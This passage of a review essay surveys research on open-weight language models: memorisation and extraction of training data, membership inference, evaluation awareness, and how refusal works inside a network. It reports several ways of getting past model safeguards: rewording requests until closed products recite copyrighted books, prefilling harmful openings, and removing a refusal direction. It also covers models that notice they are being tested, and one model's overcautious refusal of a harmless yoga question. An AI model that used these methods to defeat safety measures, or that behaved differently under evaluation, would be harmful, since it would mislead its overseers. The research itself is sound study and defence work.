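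A second experiment compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B started from the base version of Qwen 2.5 and was rewarded for solving problems correctly. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The researchers computed the probability of each training question under both models and found that many had become more likely, some rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Extracting a question with probability 10⁻⁵ would still take about 300,000 attempts for 95% confidence. The researchers don't know why this happens, since the model was rewarded for solving the questions, not for writing them. Training on mathematics might make mathematical questions more likely in general, so finding how much of the increase is memorisation requires a comparison with similar questions outside the training set.

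The extracted data were good enough to train on. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 generated examples and compared the result with a copy they had trained on the original data. The model trained on generated examples scored higher on GSM8K (78% against 74%) but lower on a test of following instructions precisely (50% against 66%). Gemini 2.5 had filtered and processed the examples, so some of their quality may come from Gemini.

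Models can memorise post-training data as well as pretraining text. The base model is usually the better place to look for memorised pretraining data, but it can't have memorised examples that the developer used only in post-training. A developer who publishes only the assistant may therefore reveal some of its post-training data. The attack that extracts this data doesn't work directly on closed models, because their providers add the chat template themselves.

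### A substitute base model for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss without a base version. Within two weeks Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a modified gpt-oss-20b that behaves much like a base model. VentureBeat (2025) reports that he first tried to get this behavior through prompts, which didn't work. He then reasoned that a small change to the weights might restore ordinary text generation if they still held most of what the model learned in pretraining.

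He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning that leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,880 rows and columns, it holds about 8.3 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 92,000, and training adjusts only these. Morris, whose Hugging Face user name is jxm, gives the details there in *gpt-oss-20b-base*. He changed three of the model's layers, training about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the total. He used roughly 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and the work took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

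Morris's model continues documents. When asked for the capital of France, it produces more quiz questions. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it gets the next two lines right and makes a mistake at the end of the fourth. Morris tried six excerpts from books, and the model reproduced three of them word for word. It gives weapon-building instructions that OpenAI's version would refuse to give. But it sometimes acts as a polite assistant when the prompt looks like a conversation, and it can still reason with the original chat template.

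According to VentureBeat, Morris says he recovered the base model's output distribution "with some error". He doesn't claim to have recovered the original weights. Very different sets of weights can produce similar probabilities, and an adapter that changes three layers can't undo changes that OpenAI may have made to every layer. According to *gpt oss*, OpenAI also post-trained the model with over 90% of its weights rounded to about 4 bits each. If the original base model stored more precise values, the published files no longer contain them.

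Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because that requires the real base model. Researchers could estimate it roughly by applying the same procedure to an assistant whose base model is public and computing the KL divergence between the substitute and the original. The result might not carry over to gpt-oss, which had different post-training.

The substitute is useful for showing that something is in gpt-oss's weights. If it reproduces a page of a novel, gpt-oss almost certainly memorised that page, unless the page was among the FineWeb documents. Failure to reproduce a page is only weak evidence that gpt-oss didn't memorise it, since the Llama experiment recovered only part of what the true base model could produce. For most other paired experiments, the substitute is a poor stand-in for the true base model. Pretraining, OpenAI's post-training and Morris's fine-tuning have all shaped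 it, so a researcher who finds an unwanted behaviour in it can't tell which of the three was responsible. Its probabilities for ordinary text also partly reflect FineWeb, which may differ a good deal from the data OpenAI used.

### Where a tendency begins

If a harmful tendency starts in pretraining, developers may need to change the pretraining data, but if it starts later, they can look for the cause in a much smaller set of examples. The question of when a tendency starts also arises for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the test misleading.

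Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, traced evaluation awareness through the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. In one version of each pair, the model is described as talking to a real user, and in the other, to an AI evaluator. The model's internal state is the list of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The average difference between the states for the two versions gives a direction, and the position of a new prompt's state along that direction indicates how test-like the state is.

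Even in the base models, the direction separated real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, at the best layers. Supervised fine-tuning, the instruction-tuning stage, made the separation clearer, and later stages changed it little. The directions in the three post-trained checkpoints were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

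Another language model graded how much awareness of being tested each reply showed. The share of replies with any sign of awareness rose after fine-tuning, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. Nearly all of the increase came from weak or ambiguous signs. Explicit awareness and deliberate adaptation to a test were slightly more common in the base models, at about 0.3% and 0.5% of replies, though these figures are based on very few replies.

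So the distinction between tests and ordinary use doesn't begin with post-training. It may still come from the instruction data in OLMo 3's mid-training, and repeating the experiment on a checkpoint from before that stage could settle this. It is also unclear how much the direction reflects being tested, since benchmark questions differ from casual chat in style as well as purpose. Across the models, a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted whether the reply mentioned a test. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal states along the direction, most of the models they tried mentioned tests more often, and in OLMo 3 this effect grew with each stage of post-training.

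### What changes inside the network

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant information or because it has the information but fails to use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined whether post-training affects the first cause or the second, using six base models and their post-trained versions. He trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states, and compared their predictions with the models' answers.

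In one test, models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't. The models often judged the human texts to be more AI-like than the AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ (the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of text, measured in standard deviations) by 0.34. Programs that only count word sequences could also tell the texts apart, so the probes may have picked up superficial features of style, but the models still didn't use that information properly in their answers.

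The other test used true and false statements, some of them negated. Probes could distinguish the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, base or post-trained. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. Post-training mostly taught these models to use what they already represented, but a researcher who had only the answers might have concluded that it taught them to understand negation.

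To locate the change, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. He also used activation patching, which copies internal states from one checkpoint into another at chosen positions in the prompt. If copying the base model's states into the post-trained model restores the base model's answers, the change must act through those states.

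For the authorship question, this was possible in two models with a checkpoint for each stage. The change happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the states of the tokens after the text, such as those of the question, carried the change, rather than the states of the text itself. In earlier layers, the text's own states also mattered in one of the two models. Post-training therefore left most of the representation unchanged but altered more than the last few steps before the answer.

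Laubrock added only 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news articles to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgements of chat messages became systematically wrong. Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests exactly, because the German texts aren't public, but they can repeat the test of negated statements. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports the general picture. It compares base and post-trained models and reports that facts stay in similar places in the network and that the direction associated with truth changes little.

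### Finding changes without knowing what to look for

These experiments began with a particular property to test. A crosscoder is a tool for finding changes from fine-tuning that nobody has thought to test for. It is a separate network that learns to describe the internal states of both models as combinations of shared concepts, with one direction for each concept in each model. If a concept's direction in the base model has zero length, fine-tuning appears to have added it.

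The crosscoder wrongly identifies some of these concepts as new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces these errors to a penalty that makes the crosscoder use as few concepts as possible. The penalty can shrink the crosscoder's base-model direction for a concept to zero even though the base model uses that concept. It can also lead the crosscoder to list a concept as new when the base model represents the same thing with a different combination of concepts.

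*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version of the crosscoder that reserves some of its concepts for differences between the models. Researchers tested it on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a specific quirk. Several had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. A version succeeded if it found a concept that researchers could strengthen or weaken to change the relevant behaviour. The new version succeeded with all ten models, while three earlier versions succeeded with six, five and four.

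Finding an unknown behaviour in a commercial assistant would be harder, because the researchers knew what each test model had learned and narrow fine-tuning changes a model far less than full post-training does. The method also needs internal states from both models, so nobody outside Moonshot AI can currently use it to examine the post-training of Kimi K3.

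## Memorisation studies with public training data and with text output only

With a base model's weights, a researcher can compute the probability the model assigns to a passage, but the weights don't show whether the passage was in the training data, how many copies there were or when the model learned it. With a fully open model, researchers can look these things up. Researchers who study closed products usually have only the model's replies and must infer everything from them.

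| Question | Fully open model | Base weights only | Text from a closed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the passage in the training data? | Search the data | Infer from probabilities or long matches | Infer from long matches |
| How many copies were there? | Count them | Unknown | Unknown |
| How probable is the passage? | Compute it | Compute it | Estimate by sampling, if it is common |
| When did the model learn it? | Test the checkpoints | Unknown | Unknown |

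### Text that only seems memorised or only seems new

The book studies used control text that the model shouldn't have seen, to avoid mistaking lucky guesses and popular quotations for memorised books. But a researcher who can't search the training data has to assume that the model hasn't seen the control text, and that assumption can be badly wrong.

For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed prompts that contained no training text. They took 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers for Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences, and searched the tested models' training data for each one. They found 358 in the smaller English dataset and 826 in the larger one. Without the search, they would have mistaken up to 41% of the sentences for new text.

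Control text published after a model's training data was collected can still contain passages the model has seen. In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B reproduced one 50-token passage from the newer articles, but that passage contained older text the model had already seen. Contaminated controls raise the score a passage needs before it counts as memorised, which makes researchers too cautious about identifying memorisation.

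### Capability and propensity to leak

Most tests of memorisation measure capability, which is whether a model can reproduce training text when a prompt is designed to make it do so. Barmina and colleagues also measured propensity, which is how often a model reproduces training text when the prompt contains none. They tested three base models: Comma, a model with 7 billion weights trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish; and the much larger OLMo 3 32B.

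The researchers first built an index of each training dataset. The index lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a program can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For OLMo 3, with about 6 trillion tokens of data, the index took up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. A second program then found the longest stretches of each model-generated text that occur word for word in the data. In a check with 360 texts taken from known documents, it found all 360 and identified the source document for 357. The other three occurred in more than ten documents, and the program retrieves at most ten.

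They generated 10,000 texts for each combination of model, dataset and prompt type. The table gives the share of texts that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The ranges cover four pairs of model and dataset, because they checked DFM Decoder against both its English and Danish data.

| Prompt | Share of outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
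| Sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Prompts made of ordinary sentences rarely led to long copies. But with no prompt, OLMo 3 produced long copies in 41.4% of its outputs, over four times as often as when it received the beginning of a training document. The lowest figure, 1.9%, comes from checking DFM Decoder's outputs against English data, although without a prompt it mostly writes Danish. The same outputs had a long match in the Danish data 11% of the time.

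To compare propensity with capability, Barmina and colleagues divide the rate without training text in the prompt (p) by the sum of that rate and the rate with training text (c):

propensity score = p / (p + c)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. For the two kinds of sentence prompt, scores were between 0.035 and 0.22. The score does not measure how much a model leaks, since a model that leaks 10% of the time in both settings gets the same 0.5 as one that leaks 0.01% of the time in both.

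Most of the longest unprompted copies were harmless. Of the 100 that the researchers examined for OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises, and about half of Comma's were licences and code. Such texts usually have many copies in the data, but duplication doesn't explain all of the copying. Even counting only stretches that occur once, Comma reproduced training text slightly more often without a prompt (6.6% of outputs) than with the beginning of a document (5.1%).

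Searching the whole dataset also revealed a weakness in the standard test, which checks only whether the model continues the document it was given. The models produced the true next 50 tokens in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches in this setting came from other documents, so the standard test would have missed them.

These results may not carry over to chatbots, because all three models are base models. Barmina and colleagues also didn't test prompts that name a book or an author without quoting either, which users often write.

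### Differences between model families

A memorisation rate measured in one family of models is a poor predictor of the rate in another. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 base models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training data and counted the next 32 as memorised if greedy decoding reproduced them all.

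Within each family, the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the families differed by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and the first OLMo generation had the lowest. OLMo 3 memorised a smaller share of its training data than OLMo 2 at the same size, although it is the more capable model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training set, which means the total amount of memorised text may be no smaller.

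The models also memorised different kinds of text. Code, mathematics and similar material made up 74% of what Pythia 12B memorised and ordinary prose 9%, while for OLMo 3 32B the figures were 44% and 48%. In most families, prose made up a larger share of what the larger models memorised. However, the comparison has no control text, and code is easy to predict, so StarCoder's 10% probably includes a lot of text that the model guessed correctly rather than memorised. The families' datasets also contain different kinds of text, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

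### When Pythia learned the text

Pythia is well suited to studying when memorisation happens. According to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Pythia models of every size were trained on the data in the same order, and that order is public. A researcher can therefore take any checkpoint and divide the data into text the model had already been trained on and text it hadn't.

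*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) compares training checkpoints to estimate how seeing a text affects the model. Suppose that between two checkpoints the model's loss (minus the log-probability per token) falls by 0.3 nats on the text it processed in that interval, and by 0.1 nats on similar text it hasn't reached yet. The 0.1 reflects general improvement, so the researcher attributes the other 0.2 to having seen the text. The unseen text is a better control than text chosen by publication date because it comes from the same dataset as the seen text.

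A passage's place in the training order seems to have little effect on whether a model memorises it. *Pythia* (2023) describes memorisation as a Poisson process, meaning that memorised passages are scattered through the order roughly at random.

Memorisation also starts early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of it happens before step 20,000, about 14% of the way through training. Most of the data was still to come, so the memorised passages presumably had many copies. The usual yes-or-no test detects this late, because a model that gets 28 of 32 tokens right still fails. Some earlier studies also began testing too late to see it. The 2023 study of predictable memorisation used seven checkpoints for most of its experiments, the first about 16% of the way through training, and *Beyond Frequency* (2025) started at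 step 20,000.

Recall of facts may follow a different schedule. *Pythia* reports that the models with at least 2.8 billion weights did better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data, but only after 65,000 steps.

### Guessing whether a text was in the data

Most open-weight models come without their training data, so researchers use membership inference to guess from a model's probabilities whether a text was in the data. The simplest method guesses that it was if the model's loss on the text is low. But the loss on a cliché is low whether or not the model has seen that particular sentence, and an unusual passage can have a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

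A stronger method called LiRA compares the model with reference models that the researcher trains on similar data, some with the passage being tested and some without it. Suppose the loss on the passage averages 2.9 nats in models trained on it and 3.1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 2.9, the odds that it was trained on the passage rise by a factor of only about 1.65. Even odds would become a probability of 62%, which is far too low to justify accusing a developer of using the passage.

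*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. LiRA worked better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. LiRA requires training reference models, and weaker methods that skip this step were unreliable. This is a problem for outsiders studying a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because they can't afford to train many comparable models.

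Reported results also depend on how researchers choose the texts. If the training texts date from 2022 and the unseen ones from 2025, a method can score well by using new names and events to tell them apart, without detecting membership. Barmina and colleagues describe the reliability of membership inference on language models as debated, citing *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Fully open models allow a fairer test because researchers know which texts the model was trained on and can compare them with unseen texts from the same source and period.

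The weak results for typical passages are consistent with the strong results for *Harry Potter*. Training on a passage once usually raises its probability only slightly, but training on it many times may make it far more probable than any comparable unseen text.

### Checking for test questions

Public data also lets researchers check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. They can search the data for each question and compare the model's scores on the questions they find with its scores on the rest. A higher score on the first group doesn't prove that the model memorised the answers, since widely copied questions may be easier. If the developer has published checkpoints, researchers can see whether the score on those questions jumps after the model trains on them.

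The training of Instella, a fully open model from the chip company AMD, shows why an exact search isn't enough. In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe using another language model to turn questions from the training set of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into small programs. They changed the numbers to produce new questions with correct answers, and added 28.5 million tokens of these to the second stage of pretraining. They also used training questions that accompany MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, for instruction tuning.

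This is legitimate because benchmarks provide training questions separately from the test questions. But it changes what Instella's GSM8K score means, since the model was trained on many similar problems. If a developer rewrote the test questions in this way, an exact search would miss them because the numbers would differ. Outsiders know about Instella's training problems because the developers published their recipe.

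### Extracting books from closed products

Researchers studying closed products can't search the training data, so they rely on matches between a model's output and existing text that are too long to be coincidence. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT with an unusual prompt that disrupted its normal behaviour, then looked for matches of at least 50 tokens in a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

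Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover entire books from four products in August and September 2025. They gave each product the opening words of a book and asked it to continue them exactly. If that worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers automatically varied the instruction until one version got past the refusals. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, so they probably missed some copied text. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

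| Product | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and the attempt failed on every model.

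Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank providers. They chose different settings for each product to get as much text as possible, and usually reported the best run. Changing two settings for Gemini greatly affected how much of *Harry Potter* it produced. The costs depend on the providers' prices and the number of requests, which is why a nearly complete copy from Claude cost almost 50 times as much as three-quarters of the book from Gemini.

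Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that researchers had already found to be highly memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, so their sample wasn't random and depended on earlier measurements of an open-weight model. Open weights also give more control over generation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Llama produced a nearly exact copy of the first 68% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" from only its first line. Anyone with the weights can repeat that run and get the same result. The Claude experiment is harder to repeat, because by late November 2025 Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product.

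### How long a match has to be

Cooper, who worked on several of these studies, has since criticised the high coverage figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning paper from the previous section. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the fine-tuning paper's main measure is invalid because it counts matches of only five words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

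Together, the replies for a book contain about 100 times as much text as the book, so common phrases have many chances to match. If "two cups on the table" appears in one reply and six times in the book, all six places count as covered. The summaries in the prompts also followed the order of the original sentences, so excluding exact overlaps doesn't remove every hint. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction.

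This is a serious objection to claims that a model memorised 85% or 90% of a book. It is less damaging to the finding that fine-tuning increased recall, because hints in the prompts don't by themselves explain why coverage rose so much after fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned model might match more short phrases because it has learned to write more like a novelist. Running the same procedure on novels published after the models' training would show how much of the increase comes from style.

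### Inferring a model's size from famous texts

Researchers have also used memorisation to estimate the size of closed models, since larger models generally remember more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested models on 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The study gave each model between 4 and 24 words from a text and asked for the next word. It also used four obscure recent texts to measure how well each model predicts words in general.

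This gave 444 accuracy figures per model. Nikolić used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of figures that varies most between models, to reduce them to a single score z. He then fitted a curve to 19 open-weight models with known sizes:

size in billions of weights = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The estimated size doubles each time z rises by about 1.1. The curve explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two, so he halved the estimates for closed models to get lower bounds. He also compared each closed model directly with the open ones. If the largest open model it clearly beat was bigger than the halved estimate, he used that model's size as the lower bound instead.

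The bounds were 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same bound as GPT-5.4, and Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may therefore have improved its models without making them larger. The shared bound is weak evidence for this, because it means only that all three models clearly beat an open model with 111 billion weights and none clearly beat the next larger open model used for comparison.

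The bounds can also be far below the true size. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are active for each token. For 16 open models of this kind, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. MiMo-V2-Pro, with about a trillion weights, had the same bound as GPT-5.4.

The method assumes that the famous texts appeared about equally often in every model's training data, and that size affects recall more than anything else. Nikolić supports the first assumption by finding that largely the same texts were easiest for different models, but this might also be because some texts are more predictable. Post-training can reduce recall as well, so a model trained not to recite books would look smaller than it is. Nikolić reports that another researcher's method, based on factual questions, put an OpenAI Mini model at 137 billion weights, while his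 own lower bound was 12 billion. These figures are compatible because his is only a lower bound, but the two methods also give opposite results on whether Anthropic's Haiku model grew or shrank between versions 3.5 and 4.5.

### What a failed extraction means

GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from their set of books when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and repeated refused requests. Since the model was the same, the first attempt had underestimated how much it had memorised. Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty reply and a notice about reciting copyrighted material. Counting only the returned text would have meant recording a failure, although the notice suggests that the model may have been reciting.

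Even without refusals or filters, sampling would miss passages that a model has memorised but is very unlikely to output, which is the case for much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. A different prompt might make the same passage much more likely. Post-training can also stop a model from producing memorised text that a little fine-tuning brings back.

A long and distinctive match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, while a failed attempt shows only that one procedure didn't recover the text from that product at the time. This evidence may be enough for a provider checking whether its customers are likely to receive copied text. It is much less useful for deciding whether to publish the weights, because people who download them can remove refusals, run the model without the provider's filters and compute the probability of any passage.

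## How researchers use open weights

Memorisation studies are a small part of the research that depends on published weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) surveyed this research more widely in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose eight families of open-weight models from 2019 to April 2024 and searched a database of scholarly articles for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers to see whether the researchers had done anything that a closed model's interface wouldn't have allowed. Of 557 papers, 258 met this test, or 242 if papers that came up under more than one family are counted once.

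| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on data for a particular task or subject | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining weights or internal states | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing the model so that it needs less memory or computation | 27% | No |
| Other modifications, such as letting it handle longer texts | 16% | No |
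| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used the weights in several ways. For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, almost always just by prompting them. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. By June 2025 the fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 MB of data, half its earlier limit, and reported only a few statistics about the training. The survey left out papers that only prompted an open model, which partly explains the contrast between open and closed models.

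Mistral accounts for 66 of the papers, Llama 2 for 58, Llama 3 for 50 and GPT-2 for 49. The other four families, Falcon, Qwen, Qwen1.5 and Phi-3, account for 35 in total. The low figures for Qwen1.5 and Phi-3 are weak evidence of how popular those models are, because the search found only 11 papers to review for each. Researchers at American organisations contributed to 65% of the papers and researchers at Chinese organisations to 38%. No other country was above 6%. University researchers contributed to 87% of the papers and company researchers to half. The survey doesn't rank individual institutions.

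These counts don't show what researchers would have done without the weights. Someone who fine-tuned Llama 2 on chemistry questions might have used a hosted service, an older open model or a small model of their own. Miller and colleagues couldn't always tell whether a hosted service would have been enough, because some papers didn't state how much data they used. Someone who studied Llama 2's internal states could have switched to another open model, but not to a closed one. So the case for open weights in general is stronger than the case for any single release.

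The survey also doesn't distinguish papers that needed a base model from papers that needed only an assistant. None of the eight families has public pretraining data, so the survey misses the research that fully open models make possible. Papers take time to appear and collect citations, so the results describe research up to 2024. Miller and colleagues add that the Hugging Face data they used to choose the families may underrepresent models from outside the United States.

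### Refusal and a single direction

Safety research is one part of this work, and a well-known example concerns how models refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal states just before its reply to 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

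r = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on other requests. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an internal state x gives:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if a state had only two numbers, (3, 5), and r̂ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 5). This removes whatever the state encoded along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged.

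Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely affected general ability. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently.

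The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one benchmark, the altered Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the requests with its standard system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and to 62.9% without it. The altered Qwen models answered most requests either way.

This experiment required the ability to read and change a model's internal states, but not a base model. Arditi and colleagues estimate that making the change permanent in a model with 70 billion weights costs less than $5 in computing. They argue that this doesn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

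In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the removal on three later models. The table also shows how well each model judged 48 moral scenarios.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

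In Llama 3.1, removing the direction stopped only about half of the refusals and damaged the model's moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is more entangled with moral judgement in this model than in the others. But this study altered one layer of each model, while Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, and that difference may partly explain the weaker result.

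Reblitz-Richardson needed a base model to study where the refusal direction comes from. In OLMo 3, the directions that separate moral from neutral text were almost complete by the end of pretraining, but the base model had only a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The precursor's cosine similarity to the final direction was 0.155, while chance would produce at most about 0.07. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of this refusal mechanism.

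One direction can control much of a model's refusal behaviour, but other research has found that it isn't the whole mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, cites work that distinguishes a model's representation of harm from its decision to refuse. A prompt that gets round the refusal may leave the representation of harm intact. The effect of refusal directions also varies between model families. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding them had a strong effect in Llama models and a small one in Gemma models.

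### Refusal in the first few tokens

Chat models often refuse with stock phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of a model's safety depends on these openings.

Researchers tested base models on harmful requests. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started the model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma 7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens.

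Qi and colleagues tested whether post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They ran base and post-trained models on the same 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and computed the KL divergence between the two output distributions at each token of the answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, where the post-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Some of the early difference may come from ordinary chat training, which also changes how replies begin, but the opening tokens also affect safety. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the post-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

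Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods cause this. Instruction-tuning examples rarely start a harmful answer and then break it off, because people don't naturally write that way. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training no longer teaches it to recover from one. When the researchers trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, it often resisted these attacks better.

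Both the experiment with supplied refusals and the KL comparison needed base weights. A researcher with only the assistant model could have shown that it fails after a harmful opening, but not that post-training had barely changed its predictions for later tokens.

The finding still holds for some standard training, though developers can avoid the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common form of preference training with a staged version. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, the staged version suppressed the harmful text 2.7 times as strongly, on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal states, read at the template tokens that normally introduce a reply, indicate harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. The model may therefore represent the harm but fail to act on it.

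### Evaluation awareness that replies don't reveal

A more recent example is the study of evaluation awareness by Heidari and colleagues, which included the comparison of OLMo 3 checkpoints discussed earlier. Its six models also include Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3 and a 49-billion-weight Nemotron model. In every model, the internal states at the best layer separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

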